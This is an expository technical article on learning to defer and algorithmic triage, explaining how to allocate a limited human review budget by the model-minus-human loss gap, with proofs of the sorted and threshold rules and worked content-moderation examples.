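# Allocating a limited human review budget by the loss gap between model and human

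## The decision problem when people can review only some cases

Organisations that face large numbers of similar decisions often leave most of them to a machine-learning model and employ people to make the rest. For example, software at an eye clinic can grade photographs of the retina and pass some to a doctor, and software at a social network can take down abusive posts and pass some to a moderator. People are slower and more expensive than software, so the organisation has to choose which cases they review. Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the names *learning to defer* and *algorithmic triage*, and treat it as an optimisation problem. If every review takes the same amount of human capacity and the harm from separate mistakes adds up, total harm is lowest when people get the cases where the model's expected harm exceeds their own by the most. These are not necessarily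 the cases the model gets wrong most often, because people may get those wrong even more often.

### The setting: a queue of posts

Social media platforms receive far more posts than people can review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content on TikTok in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, according to the company's own figures, reported by Social Media Today. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites an Axios report that AI does half of Meta's content review and will do more by the end of the year.

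Each post on such a platform in a given day is a *case*. Its *features* are whatever the model receives as input, such as the words, the image and the age of the account. Its *label* is the right answer, which here is whether the post breaks the platform's rules. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) use the same yes-or-no version of moderation in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions. They warn that it oversimplifies the task, because the rules are vague and change often, and the meaning of a message may depend on an event that happened off the platform. A moderator may know about that event, but the model has only the features.

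The model makes a decision on every post. *Deferral* means handing a post to a human *reviewer*, whose decision replaces the model's. (Many papers call the reviewer an "expert".) The *review budget* is the maximum number of posts that can go to reviewers, written $k$ as a count and $b$ as a share of all posts. With 10,000 posts and capacity for 200 reviews, $k = 200$ and $b = 0.02$.

A *loss* is a number for how bad a decision is. Under 0-1 loss, an error has a loss of 1 and a correct decision 0. A platform may instead assign a loss of 20 to leaving up a threat and 1 to deleting a harmless joke. The loss may also depend on whether the model or the human made the mistake. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, write separate loss functions for the model and the human. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic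 Automation Problem*, multiply the algorithm's losses by a constant to cover planners who mind automated errors more than human ones.

Either the model or a reviewer decides each post. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes learning to defer as this kind of mutually exclusive choice and contrasts it with arrangements in which a human decides every case and the system controls only what information the human sees.

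### The objective and the loss gap

Number the posts from 1 to $n$. For post $i$, write $x_i$ for the features, $y_i$ for the label, $m_i$ for the model's decision and $h_i$ for the decision a reviewer would make. The loss of a decision is $\ell(\text{decision}, y_i)$. If $S$ is the set of deferred posts, the task is to choose $S$ so as to minimise

$$L(S) = \sum_{i \notin S} \ell(m_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \in S} \ell(h_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to } |S| \le k.$$

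The problem is to choose at most $k$ posts for human review so that the sum of the model's losses on the posts it keeps and the reviewers' losses on the posts they get is as small as possible. A platform may leave some reviews unused, and should if reviewers would do worse than the model on every remaining post.

For a stream of cases with no fixed end, the average loss takes the place of the sum and the share $b$ takes the place of the count. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, write a policy $\pi(x)$ that equals 1 when a case with features $x$ goes to a human and 0 when it stays with the model, and minimise

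$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\pi(x))\,\ell(m(x),y) + \pi(x)\,\ell(h,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)] \le b.$$

Moving one post from the model to a reviewer changes only that post's term in the sum of losses. The sum falls by the *realised loss gap*, $d_i = \ell(m_i, y_i) - \ell(h_i, y_i)$, which is the model's loss minus the reviewer's. A positive gap means that the reviewer did better. Under 0-1 loss, the gap is 1 when only the reviewer is right, −1 when only the model is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong.

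Nobody can compute the realised gap in time to use it. It requires the true label and the reviewer's decision, and by then the platform has already spent the review. An allocation has to work instead with the *expected loss gap*, the average realised gap among cases with the same features:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m(x), y) - \ell(h, y) \,\big|\, x\big].$$

Under 0-1 loss, this is the probability that the model errs minus the probability that the reviewer errs. If the model gets 40% of a certain kind of post wrong and reviewers get 10% wrong, the gap is 0.30, and reviewing ten such posts prevents three mistakes on average. "Gap" without a qualifier means this expected gap. Papers differ in their sign convention. The triage score of Raghu and colleagues subtracts the algorithm's loss from the human's, which reverses the ranking, so the cases with the highest scores go to the algorithm.

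An overall comparison of model and human performance doesn't show the gap between them on particular cases. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays two claims made to the *Guardian*. Meta said that in its latest tests its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content. Meta employees said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Neither source is neutral, but both claims could be true. A model can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still do much worse than them on sarcastic posts in a language with few speakers, where human review would be worthwhile.

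The human's expected loss needs as much care as the model's. Lykouris and Weng assume that a review reveals a post's true harmfulness, so the reviewer's loss is zero and the gap equals the model's expected loss. This simplifies their analysis of queues, but moderation decisions are sometimes wrong. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' internal procedures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This is not the reviewers' error rate, because the figure doesn't separate human from automated decisions and users presumably appeal the decisions that look wrong to them. *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) makes the milder assumption that humans can err but the size of their error is known, and lists relaxing this assumption among its suggestions for future work.

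Reviewers also disagree with one another, so the gap uses the average of their losses, which can be much larger than the loss of their average answer. Suppose that moderators score the severity of a post from 1 to 5, that the loss is the squared error, and that the right score is 3. If half the moderators say 2 and half say 4, their average answer is 3, which has a loss of zero, but whichever moderator gets the post will incur a loss of 1. Okati and colleagues prove that, for squared error, putting the average human prediction into the objective biases it whenever human predictions vary among cases with the same features.

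### Abstaining, deferring and deferring under a limit

Three problems have similar names in this literature, and their solutions can differ for the same posts. The error probabilities below are invented, and the loss is 0-1.

| Post | Model errs | Reviewer errs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic joke | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Slang that reviewers do not know | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Remark about an event off the platform | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
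| Copy of a known spam advert | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

In the oldest problem, *abstaining at a fixed penalty*, the model may decline to answer, and each abstention adds a set amount to the total loss. The problem doesn't describe what happens to the case afterwards. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the well-known best policy, which is to pick the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstain if even that loss exceeds the penalty. At a penalty of 0.25, the model abstains on the joke, the slang and the remark. Abstaining on the slang is a poor choice if the reviewers who then get the post are wrong half the time, but a single penalty for all cases can't reflect that. The penalty is also awkward to set. Franc and colleagues mention applications in which errors and abstentions are measured in different physical units.

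*Deferring to a human who also errs* replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining with the reviewer's own expected loss. Now the joke and the remark go to reviewers and the slang stays with the model, although the model is least reliable on the slang. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give a medical example in *Predict Responsibly*. A model detects non-pigmented melanoma badly, but the doctor detects it worse, so the model should probably decide those cases despite its uncertainty. They also prove that abstention at a fixed penalty is the special case in which the human has the same loss $\alpha$ on every case. Deferring at an extra penalty of $\gamma - \alpha$ per case is then equivalent to abstaining at a penalty of $\gamma$.

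A price per case doesn't cap the number of reviews. On a day with twice as many sarcastic posts, reviewers would get twice as many of them. *Deferring under a hard limit* caps the number at $k$. With $k = 1$, only the joke goes to a reviewer, and the expected number of mistakes on the four posts falls from 1.16 with no review to 0.86. Reviewing the remark instead would leave 1.01. Reviewing the slang, where the model errs most, would leave 1.21, more than with no review.

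When the number of reviews is limited, whether a post gets reviewed depends on the other posts in the batch. The remark misses its review only because the joke is in the same batch. If each review had a price instead, one could decide each post on its own. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, explain that a limit is the better description when nobody can put a precise cost on an abstention and the bottleneck is how fast somebody can process the cases that the model hands over. That fits a moderation team with a fixed number of people on shift.

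However, a method can stay within a review budget without accounting for who reviews the cases or how well they do it. For example, the classifier of Shekhar and colleagues may abstain on up to a fixed share of inputs without penalty, and only its errors on the remaining inputs count.

### Where the formulation came from

The option to abstain, or *reject option*, goes back to C. K. Chow. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, date its study to 1970, when Chow published a much-cited paper on the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Shekhar and colleagues trace it to a 1957 paper in which Chow derived the best classifier both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a limit on the abstention rate. Both versions of the problem therefore date from the same paper, although most later work used the penalty. In 2021, Franc and colleagues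 wrote that they knew of no formal definition of the problem of minimising the average loss on answered cases while answering at least a given share of them, but Shekhar and colleagues had set out a very similar problem two years earlier.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term "learning to defer." In their two-stage system, a model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker. The designers cannot retrain that decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks but may be biased or inconsistent. Madras and colleagues allow for a penalty on each deferral but do not limit the number of deferrals.

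Raghu and colleagues introduced the cap on human effort in a paper about automation. They argued that automating a task includes deciding which instances to automate, and they used the word *triage* for any process in which an algorithm alone handles some instances and others receive human attention. Their planner has a budget of $B$ units of human effort and may spend several units on one instance, for example on a second opinion. If every deferred instance gets exactly one unit, the planner can defer at most $B$ instances, as in the moderation queue.

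De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, then stated nearly the same objective as above for a finite batch, with human errors on the outsourced cases, model errors on the rest and a limit on the number outsourced. They fitted the model, a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), while choosing the cases, which makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance of it quickly. Choosing cases for a fixed model is far easier. In 2021 Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez limited the share of cases outsourced instead of the number, and proved that for any fixed model the best policy defers to humans the cases whose gap is above a cut-off.

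By then the subject had several names. Besides algorithmic triage, Okati and colleagues mention "learning to defer to an expert" and two other names, which describe the model as complementing humans or as having their assistance. Confusingly, they treat plain "learning to defer" as a separate line of work, in which no human makes predictions and the classifier incurs a constant loss for each deferral, and they count Madras and colleagues as part of it. That description fits the reject option but not Madras and colleagues, whose objective contains the decision-maker's loss on each case and whose theorem singles out constant loss as the special case. Later authors have not kept to the distinction either. Charusaie and Samadi use "learn-to-defer" for an objective that counts the human's loss on deferred cases and the model's loss on the others, and one of the constraints they consider is an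 "expert intervention budget" that limits the probability of deferral. Apart from the notation and the separate loss functions, this is the triage problem of Okati and colleagues.

Earlier papers on triage and human assistance had already capped human effort, but they can be easy to miss because the literature uses different terms for the problem. Lykouris and Weng wrote in 2024 that, to the best of their knowledge, the literature had not considered the impact of limited capacity for learning to defer. Their paper models limited capacity as a queue of posts waiting for a reviewer, and the earlier papers do not model a queue.

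## The sorted rule and the exchange argument that proves it

An organisation that knows the gap on every case in a batch can use the *sorted rule*, which is to rank the cases by gap and defer the top $k$, leaving out any case whose gap is zero or negative. No other set of deferrals within the budget has a lower expected loss. The rule also avoids comparing every possible set, which would be impractical. With 10,000 posts and 200 reviews, there are more than $10^{424}$ ways to use all the reviews.

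### Why only the gaps matter

Write $M_i$ for the model's expected loss on case $i$ and $H_i$ for the reviewer's, so that the gap is $g_i = M_i - H_i$. If reviewers get the cases in $S$, the expected total loss is

$$L(S) = \sum_{i \notin S} M_i + \sum_{i \in S} H_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i - \sum_{i \in S} (M_i - H_i) = L(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i.$$

The second expression adds the model's loss on the deferred cases to the first sum and then subtracts it. $L(\varnothing)$ is the loss when the model decides every case, so it does not depend on which cases the organisation defers. The task is therefore to choose at most $k$ gaps with the largest possible sum.

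Raghu and colleagues used the same subtraction in 2019 to show that a planner who has fixed the share of automated cases only needs to rank the cases by gap.

The formula holds even if mistakes on different cases are correlated, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. It also doesn't depend on how often the model and the reviewer make the same mistake, so a platform needs only the model's average loss and the reviewer's average loss on each kind of post. However, the rule only minimises *expected* loss. On a particular day, the reviewer may get the sarcastic joke wrong when the model would have got it right, and a different allocation would have done better in hindsight.

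The same formula applies to a set of deferrals chosen by other means. Deferring the set beats full automation if its gaps sum to more than zero. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves a version of this for a reviewer who is equally accurate on every case. Deferring a set then raises overall accuracy exactly when the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the model's accuracy on that set. The paper's model uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. One deferral policy deferred 44% of the test days, and the model was right on 93.05% of those days. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time should therefore add about $0.44 \times (0.95 - 0.9305)$, or 0.9 percentage points, to overall accuracy. In the paper's simulations, accuracy was 92.7% without review, 93.6% with this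 reviewer, and 91.3% with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time.

A set can have a positive sum, though, and still contain cases on which the reviewer does worse than the model.

### The rule on eight cases

The eight cases below are invented. The loss is 0-1, so each entry in the second and third columns is a probability of error. The cases are sorted by gap, and the last column gives the total loss after deferring that case and every case above it.

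| Case | Model loss | Human loss | Gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| H | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 1.42 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.47 |

The model's loss on its own is 2.35. With $k = 3$, the rule defers B, C and H, and the loss falls to $2.35 - 0.30 - 0.25 - 0.20 = 1.60$. With $k = 5$, it also defers E and A, and the loss falls to 1.40, the lowest that any allocation can reach. Deferring all eight items, which is the same as having no model, gives 1.47. People do much better than the model on this batch overall, but leaving D and F to the model still reduces the loss.

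A program that applies the rule computes the $n$ gaps, sorts them from largest to smallest, and defers cases in that order until it has deferred $k$ or reaches a gap that is not positive. Sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$, which is roughly 130,000 comparisons for 10,000 posts, and gives the answer for every budget at once. If only one budget matters, the program can instead use a selection algorithm such as quickselect, which finds the $k$ largest gaps without putting them in order and takes average time proportional to $n$. Either computation is trivial compared with running the model on 10,000 posts.

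Okati and colleagues describe nearly the same rule from the model's side. In their version, the model keeps the

$$\max\big(\lceil (1-b)\,n \rceil,\; p\big)$$

cases with the smallest gaps, where $p$ is the number of cases with a negative gap. In the table, $p = 2$. With $b = 3/8$, the model keeps five cases and reviewers get three. With $b = 1$, reviewers have time for all eight cases, but the model still keeps D and F. The only difference from the sorted rule is that G goes to a reviewer if there is room, since its gap is zero and not negative. This doesn't change the loss, but it uses up a review.

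### The exchange argument

An *exchange argument* proves that a choice is optimal by showing that any other choice can be turned into it through a series of changes, none of which makes the result worse. Here the starting choice is any set $S$ of at most $k$ cases.

Suppose that some case $i$ in $S$ has a smaller gap than some case $j$ outside $S$. Send $j$ to a reviewer instead of $i$, and call the new set $S'$. It has as many cases as $S$, so it fits the budget, and its loss is lower by the difference between the two gaps:

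$$L(S') = L(S) + g_i - g_j < L(S).$$

We repeat the swap until no such pair remains. Every deferred case then has a gap at least as large as that of every case left to the model.

Next, we return to the model any deferred case whose gap is zero or negative. Returning case $i$ changes the loss by $g_i$, so the loss falls or stays the same. The deferred set gets smaller, so it still fits the budget.

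Finally, suppose the set has fewer than $k$ cases and some cases with positive gaps remain with the model. Deferring the one with the largest gap reduces the loss by that gap. We can repeat this step until the budget runs out or no cases with positive gaps remain with the model.

The process ends with a set that the sorted rule could have picked. No step raised the loss, so this set's loss is no higher than that of $S$. Since $S$ could have been any set within the budget, no such set has a lower loss than the sorted rule's.

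For example, suppose the budget is three and somebody defers A, B and D, the cases on which the model's loss is highest. The total loss is 2.05. Swapping D for C lowers it by 0.30 to 1.75, and swapping A for H lowers it by 0.15 to 1.60. The set is now B, C and H, and no further swap lowers the loss. With a budget of seven, somebody might defer everything except F, for a loss of 1.45. Swapping D for F lowers the loss to 1.42. Returning F to the model lowers it to 1.40, and returning G does not change it.

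The swapping has to end because each swap strictly lowers the loss, so no set can repeat, and there are finitely many sets. If each swap removes the deferred case with the smallest gap and adds the outside case with the largest, an added case never has to leave, so $k$ swaps are enough. The other two steps end because one only removes cases from the set and the other only adds them.

Yu and colleagues prove the same result in one sentence. They argue that deferring a case changes the total by the same amount whatever else the organisation defers, so the problem is to pick the $k$ largest savings. The exchange argument is longer, but it makes it easier to see which step fails when an assumption doesn't hold.

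### Ties, and budgets that must be used up

The sorted rule always finds an optimal set, but there may be others. If at least $k$ cases have positive gaps, the optimal set is unique when the $k$-th largest gap is larger than the next one. With $k = 3$ in the table, H has a gap of 0.20 and E has 0.15, so B, C and H form the only optimal set. If E's gap were also 0.20, a platform could defer either H or E as its third case with the same total loss, and could choose between them by another criterion, such as which post has been waiting longer.

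If fewer than $k$ cases have positive gaps, the optimal set is unique when no gap is exactly zero. G's gap is zero, so with $k = 6$ the platform loses 1.40 whether or not it defers G. The sorted rule leaves G with the model because a review takes someone's time, even though the loss doesn't include that time.

So far, $k$ has been a maximum, but sometimes an organisation must make exactly $k$ reviews, for instance when a contract guarantees the reviewers a certain amount of work. The best set then consists of the $k$ largest gaps, even if some are negative, and the swapping step alone proves this. In the table, both kinds of budget give the same loss up to $k = 6$. If $k$ is a maximum, the loss then stays at 1.40, but it rises to 1.42 with exactly seven reviews and 1.47 with exactly eight.

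Researchers who compare ways of ranking cases often fix the number of reviews too, so that every method gets the same amount of human help. When Yu and colleagues made each method review exactly the same share of days, the cost sometimes rose as the share grew. They explain that this is expected when a method has to make reviews that do more harm than good. When they ran a check with an oracle and an "at most $k$" budget, the cost never rose.

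In a later test on ten other river stations, Yu and colleagues again required every policy to review a fixed share of cases, this time 10%, 30% or 50%. They argue that a policy allowed to review fewer would do at least as well, which would make their cost figures conservative. The proof supports this only if the policy uses the true savings. A policy that uses estimates may skip reviews that would have helped, and Yu and colleagues conclude that their risk ranking did not transfer to the new rivers.

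### What happens as the budget grows

Write $g_{(1)} \ge g_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge g_{(n)}$ for the gaps in descending order and $L^*(k)$ for the lowest loss with at most $k$ deferrals. The sorted rule gives

$$L^*(k) = L(\varnothing) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max\big(g_{(j)},\, 0\big).$$

Two properties follow from this formula, and Yu and colleagues prove both in their Proposition 2.

The optimal sets are *nested*, meaning that the best set for a small budget is part of the best set for any larger one. Going from $k$ to $k + 1$ adds the next case on the list, or nothing if its gap is not positive. Nesting requires the organisation to break ties the same way each time. If staff absences cut a moderation team's capacity for the day from 200 reviews to 180, the team drops the last 20 posts on its list and keeps the rest. Nesting also means that the share of the model's errors that reach a reviewer can't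 fall when the budget grows.

The optimal loss is also *convex* in $k$, meaning that each additional review lowers the loss by no more than the one before. The change from one more review is

$$L^*(k) - L^*(k-1) = -\max\big(g_{(k)},\, 0\big),$$

and the gaps on the right get smaller as $k$ grows. In the table, successive reviews save 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and then nothing. If the *budget curve* of a system that follows the sorted rule has a stretch where returns increase, either the estimates of the gaps are wrong or one of the rule's assumptions fails.

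The curve for exactly $k$ reviews is also convex, because its steps are the same gaps without the cutoff at zero. It falls and then rises, as in the last column of the table.

Because of convexity, giving similar batches very different budgets wastes reviews. Suppose a platform receives the eight cases above on both Monday and Tuesday and has eight reviews for the two days. Four reviews on each day give a total loss of $1.45 + 1.45 = 2.90$. Six on Monday and two on Tuesday give $1.40 + 1.80 = 3.20$.

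Because of convexity, a manager can stop as soon as the next review would save less than it costs. If a review costs 0.10 in the same units as the loss, the first four reviews in the table are worth doing and the fifth, which saves 0.05, is not. Subtracting the cost from every gap doesn't change the ranking, but it moves the stopping point from a gap of zero to a gap equal to the cost.

Yu and colleagues include such a price from the start. They rank days by *expected saving*, which is the expected cost of leaving a day to the model minus the expected cost of a review, including a fee of 1. A missed warm day costs 100 and a false alarm costs 3, a ratio that they call illustrative. Suppose the model predicts that the water is cool, with a 4% chance that it is wrong. Leaving the day to the model has an expected cost of $0.04 \times 100 = 4$. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time brings an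 expected cost of

$$1 + 0.05 \times (0.04 \times 100 + 0.96 \times 3) \approx 1.34,$$

so the review saves about 2.66. Now suppose the model predicts warm water, with a 20% chance that it is wrong. The expected cost is only $0.20 \times 3 = 0.60$, which is less than the fee, so the review isn't worth making.

Both properties require that each gap stays the same as the budget changes. The gaps do change in the simplest allocation that Raghu and colleagues consider, which divides a fixed amount of human effort evenly among the deferred cases. Each case gets less effort when more are deferred, so its score depends on the share of cases deferred. Sorting by score is still optimal for any one share, but the order may change between shares. The best sets therefore need not be nested, and Raghu and colleagues evaluate the possible shares one by one.

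### Whether chance could do better

A *randomised rule* may defer a case with some probability between 0 and 1, and only has to meet the budget on average. It sounds more flexible than the sorted rule, but it gains very little. If $q_i$ is the probability of deferring case $i$, the expected loss is

$$L(\varnothing) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, g_i \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \le bn.$$

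The same exchange argument applies, with small amounts of probability moving from cases with smaller gaps to cases with larger ones. The best randomised rule therefore defers cases with certainty from the top of the list until less than one whole review is left, then defers the next case with probability equal to the remaining fraction if its gap is positive. When $bn$ is a whole number, no fraction is left, so this is the sorted rule.

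With $b = 0.4$, the eight cases allow 3.2 reviews on average. The sorted rule can use only three, for a total loss of 1.60. The best randomised rule also defers E with probability 0.2, which lowers the expected loss by $0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.03$, or less than 0.004 per case.

In general, the advantage per case is the unused fraction of a review times the next gap, divided by $n$. The fraction is less than 1, and under 0-1 loss no gap exceeds 1, so the advantage is less than $1/n$. This bound is the second half of Theorem F.1 of Charusaie and Samadi, which concerns a fixed classifier and a dataset of $n$ cases with known labels and human decisions, so its gaps are realised gaps. They state that deferring by the sorted difference in loss is the best deterministic rule for that dataset and is at most $1/n$ worse in average loss than the best randomised rule. With 10,000 posts, this difference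 is at most one mistake in the whole batch. The bound depends on the scale of the loss. If leaving up a threat has a loss of 20, a gap can be as large as 20, and the bound becomes $20/n$.

The theorem also assumes that no two cases have the same features. A deterministic rule that looks only at features can't send one of two identical posts to a reviewer and leave the other with the model. This is why Charusaie and Samadi can prove elsewhere in the same paper that finding the best deterministic rule under a budget is NP-hard. In that proof, some feature values are more common than others, so deferring them uses more of the budget. Choosing which values to defer is then a *knapsack problem*, the problem of choosing which items of different weights and values to pack into a limited space. A platform with an actual queue can avoid this difficulty by sending some of a set of identical posts to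 reviewers and leaving the rest with the model.

Charusaie and Samadi give pseudocode for the rule in their Algorithm 2, but its two branches appear to be swapped. The algorithm collects the set $A$ of cases on which the human's loss is no higher than the model's. As printed, it defers all of $A$ if $A$ has at least $bn$ cases, and otherwise defers the $bn$ cases with the largest gaps. On the eight cases above, $A$ consists of A, B, C, E, G and H. With a budget of three, the printed version would defer all six, twice as many as allowed. With a budget of seven, it would also defer F, which raises the loss from 1.40 to 1.42.

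The correct rule is to defer all of $A$ if it has at most $bn$ cases, and otherwise to defer the $bn$ cases with the largest gaps, rounding $bn$ down if necessary. The pseudocode in Charusaie and Samadi's published NeurIPS version, where the theorem is number G.1, has the same mistake as the preprint. Their description in words, just before the theorem, is correct, so the mistake matters only to someone who implements the pseudocode as printed.

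### What the proof assumes

The argument uses four assumptions about the cases and the reviewers.

- Every review takes the same amount of the budget. This is why a swap never breaks the limit. If H took twice as long to review as E, replacing E with H might not fit.
- The total loss is the sum of the losses on separate cases. If ten copies of a threatening post are online, removing nine of them may achieve almost nothing, and the value of the tenth removal then depends on the other nine.
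- The organisation knows the gaps. With known gaps, the sorted rule can't do worse than the model alone, but with estimated gaps it can. When Yu and colleagues set the cost of a missed warm day at 5, a policy that reviewed only days with a positive estimated saving cost 0.275 per day, against 0.268 for full automation.
- The reviewer's expected loss on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the reviewer gets. If a long queue makes reviewers careless, deferring one more case changes the gaps of all the others.

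The argument also assumes that the budget is the only constraint. Charusaie and Samadi consider others, such as *demographic parity*, which limits the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. A swap that lowers the loss may widen that difference. Under such a limit, the best deferral rule also depends on the person's group and on how likely the human is to give a positive decision, so ranking by gap alone is not enough.

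## From a finite batch to a cut-off for future cases

The sorted rule works only once the whole batch has arrived. A moderation team that wants to act on a threatening post within minutes can't wait until midnight to see how it ranks among the day's posts. The team can instead use a *threshold rule*, which defers a post to a human when its gap exceeds a cut-off. The team works out the cut-off in advance from the mix of posts it expects, and can then apply it to each post as it arrives.

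### Putting a price on the budget

Suppose that cases arrive as independent draws from a fixed distribution, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability, between 0 and 1, that a case with features $x$ goes to a reviewer. The subtraction that worked for a batch works here too. The average loss is

$$L(\pi) = L(0) - \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,g(x)] \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)] \le b,$$

where $L(0)$ is the average loss with no reviews. The task is to make the average saving, $\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,g(x)]$, as large as possible.

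The budget makes each decision depend on all the others. A *Lagrangian* removes this dependence by replacing the limit with a price. Charge the organisation $\tau \ge 0$ for each review and credit it with $\tau b$, the value of its whole budget at that price. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,(g(x) - \tau)] + \tau b.$$

With no limit left, the organisation can decide each case separately. A review is worth its price if the gap is above $\tau$ and not if the gap is below $\tau$. If the two are equal, it makes no difference. The largest value of the objective is therefore

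$$D(\tau) = \tau b + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(x) - \tau,\, 0)\big].$$

No policy within the budget can save more than $D(\tau)$. Such a policy defers at most a share $b$ of cases, so the credit covers its charges, and its actual saving is no larger than its value under the priced objective. This is true at every price, so the most informative price is the one that makes $D$ smallest. That price is the cut-off in Theorem 3 of Okati and colleagues. For any fixed model, the theorem defers a case when its gap exceeds

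$$t = \underset{\tau \ge 0}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tau b + \max(g(x) - \tau,\, 0)\big].$$

For example, suppose that 20% of posts have a gap of 0.30, 50% have a gap of 0.10 and 30% have a gap of −0.05, and that reviewers can take 40% of posts.

| Price $\tau$ | Share of posts worth reviewing at that price | $D(\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 70% | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | anything from 20% to 70% | 0.080 |
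| 0.20 | 20% | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | anything from 0% to 20% | 0.120 |

A cut-off of 0.05 would send 70% of posts to review, more than the platform can handle. A cut-off of 0.20 would send only 20% and leave half its capacity idle. The right cut-off is 0.10, which sends exactly 40% to review, filling the platform's capacity, and minimizes $D$. No policy within the budget saves more than 0.08 per post.

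### What the cut-off measures

When the price rises slightly, $D$ changes at a rate of $b$ minus the share of cases with gaps above the price. $D$ therefore falls as long as more than a share $b$ of cases have gaps above the price, and stops falling once that share is $b$ or less. One value of the cut-off that always works is

$$t = \max\Big\{\inf\{c : P(g(x) > c) \le b\},\; 0\Big\}.$$

The first term is a quantile of the gap distribution, the 98th percentile when $b = 0.02$. A platform can estimate it by computing the gaps on 10,000 past posts and taking the 201st largest, since exactly 200 posts have a larger gap if no two gaps are equal.

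The zero in the formula has the same effect as leaving out non-positive gaps in the sorted rule. If reviewers in the example could take 80% of posts, the relevant quantile would be −0.05, so the cut-off would be zero. The platform would then defer 70% of posts and leave the remaining capacity unused.

The cut-off is also the expected loss that one more review would prevent. If the platform in the example receives 10,000 posts a day and raises its budget from 40% to 41%, it reviews 100 more posts a day, each with a gap of 0.10, and prevents ten more mistakes on average. At a budget of exactly 20%, every cut-off between 0.10 and 0.30 minimises $D$, because the last review saved 0.30 and the next would save 0.10.

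A platform can therefore compare teams by their cut-offs. If the cut-off is 0.05 for images and 0.20 for text, and the reviewers can do either job equally well, the platform should move reviews from images to text until the cut-offs are equal.

### Cases exactly at the cut-off

A strict cut-off of 0.10 in the example defers only the posts with a gap of 0.30. It uses half the budget and saves $0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.06$ per post, which is less than the 0.08 that $D$ allows. Deferring the posts at 0.10 as well would send 70% of posts to reviewers, which is too many. The complete rule defers some of them:

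$$\pi^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) > t, \\[2pt] \dfrac{b - P(g(x) > t)}{P(g(x) = t)} & \text{if } g(x) = t \text{ and } t > 0, \\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The fraction is the budget that remains after deferring everything above the cut-off, divided by the share of cases at the cut-off. In the example it is $(0.40 - 0.20)/0.50 = 0.40$. The platform defers every post with a gap of 0.30 and each post with a gap of 0.10 with probability 0.40, and saves

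$$0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.08.$$

This equals $D(0.10)$, so no policy within the budget does better. The same reasoning proves the rule in general. If $t$ is positive, the rule uses the whole budget, so the charges and the credit cancel. If $t$ is zero, both are zero. Either way, the rule makes a best choice on every case when each review is charged $t$, so its saving equals $D(t)$. A strict cut-off falls short of $D(t)$ by $t$ times the budget it leaves unused, which here is $0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$.

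Ties can occur even when posts have many features, because posts that look quite different can have the same gap. Charusaie and Samadi give an extreme example in their Appendix E. The features follow a continuous distribution but carry no information about the label, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model is therefore wrong with probability 1/2 on every case, while the human is never wrong, so every gap is 1/2. A cut-off below 1/2 would defer every case and one above 1/2 would defer none, so the cut-off is exactly 1/2. Deferring only cases with gaps above the cut-off would defer none, leaving an average loss of 1/2. Deferring each case at random with probability $b$ lowers the loss to $(1-b)/2$, which is 0.40 when $b = 0.20$.

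The policy with a strict cut-off is therefore optimal if the cut-off is zero or if the share of cases above it is exactly $b$. The share is always exactly $b$ when the gap has a continuous distribution and the budget binds. Otherwise Theorem 3, which is printed as holding for any model and any budget, needs the extra line for ties.

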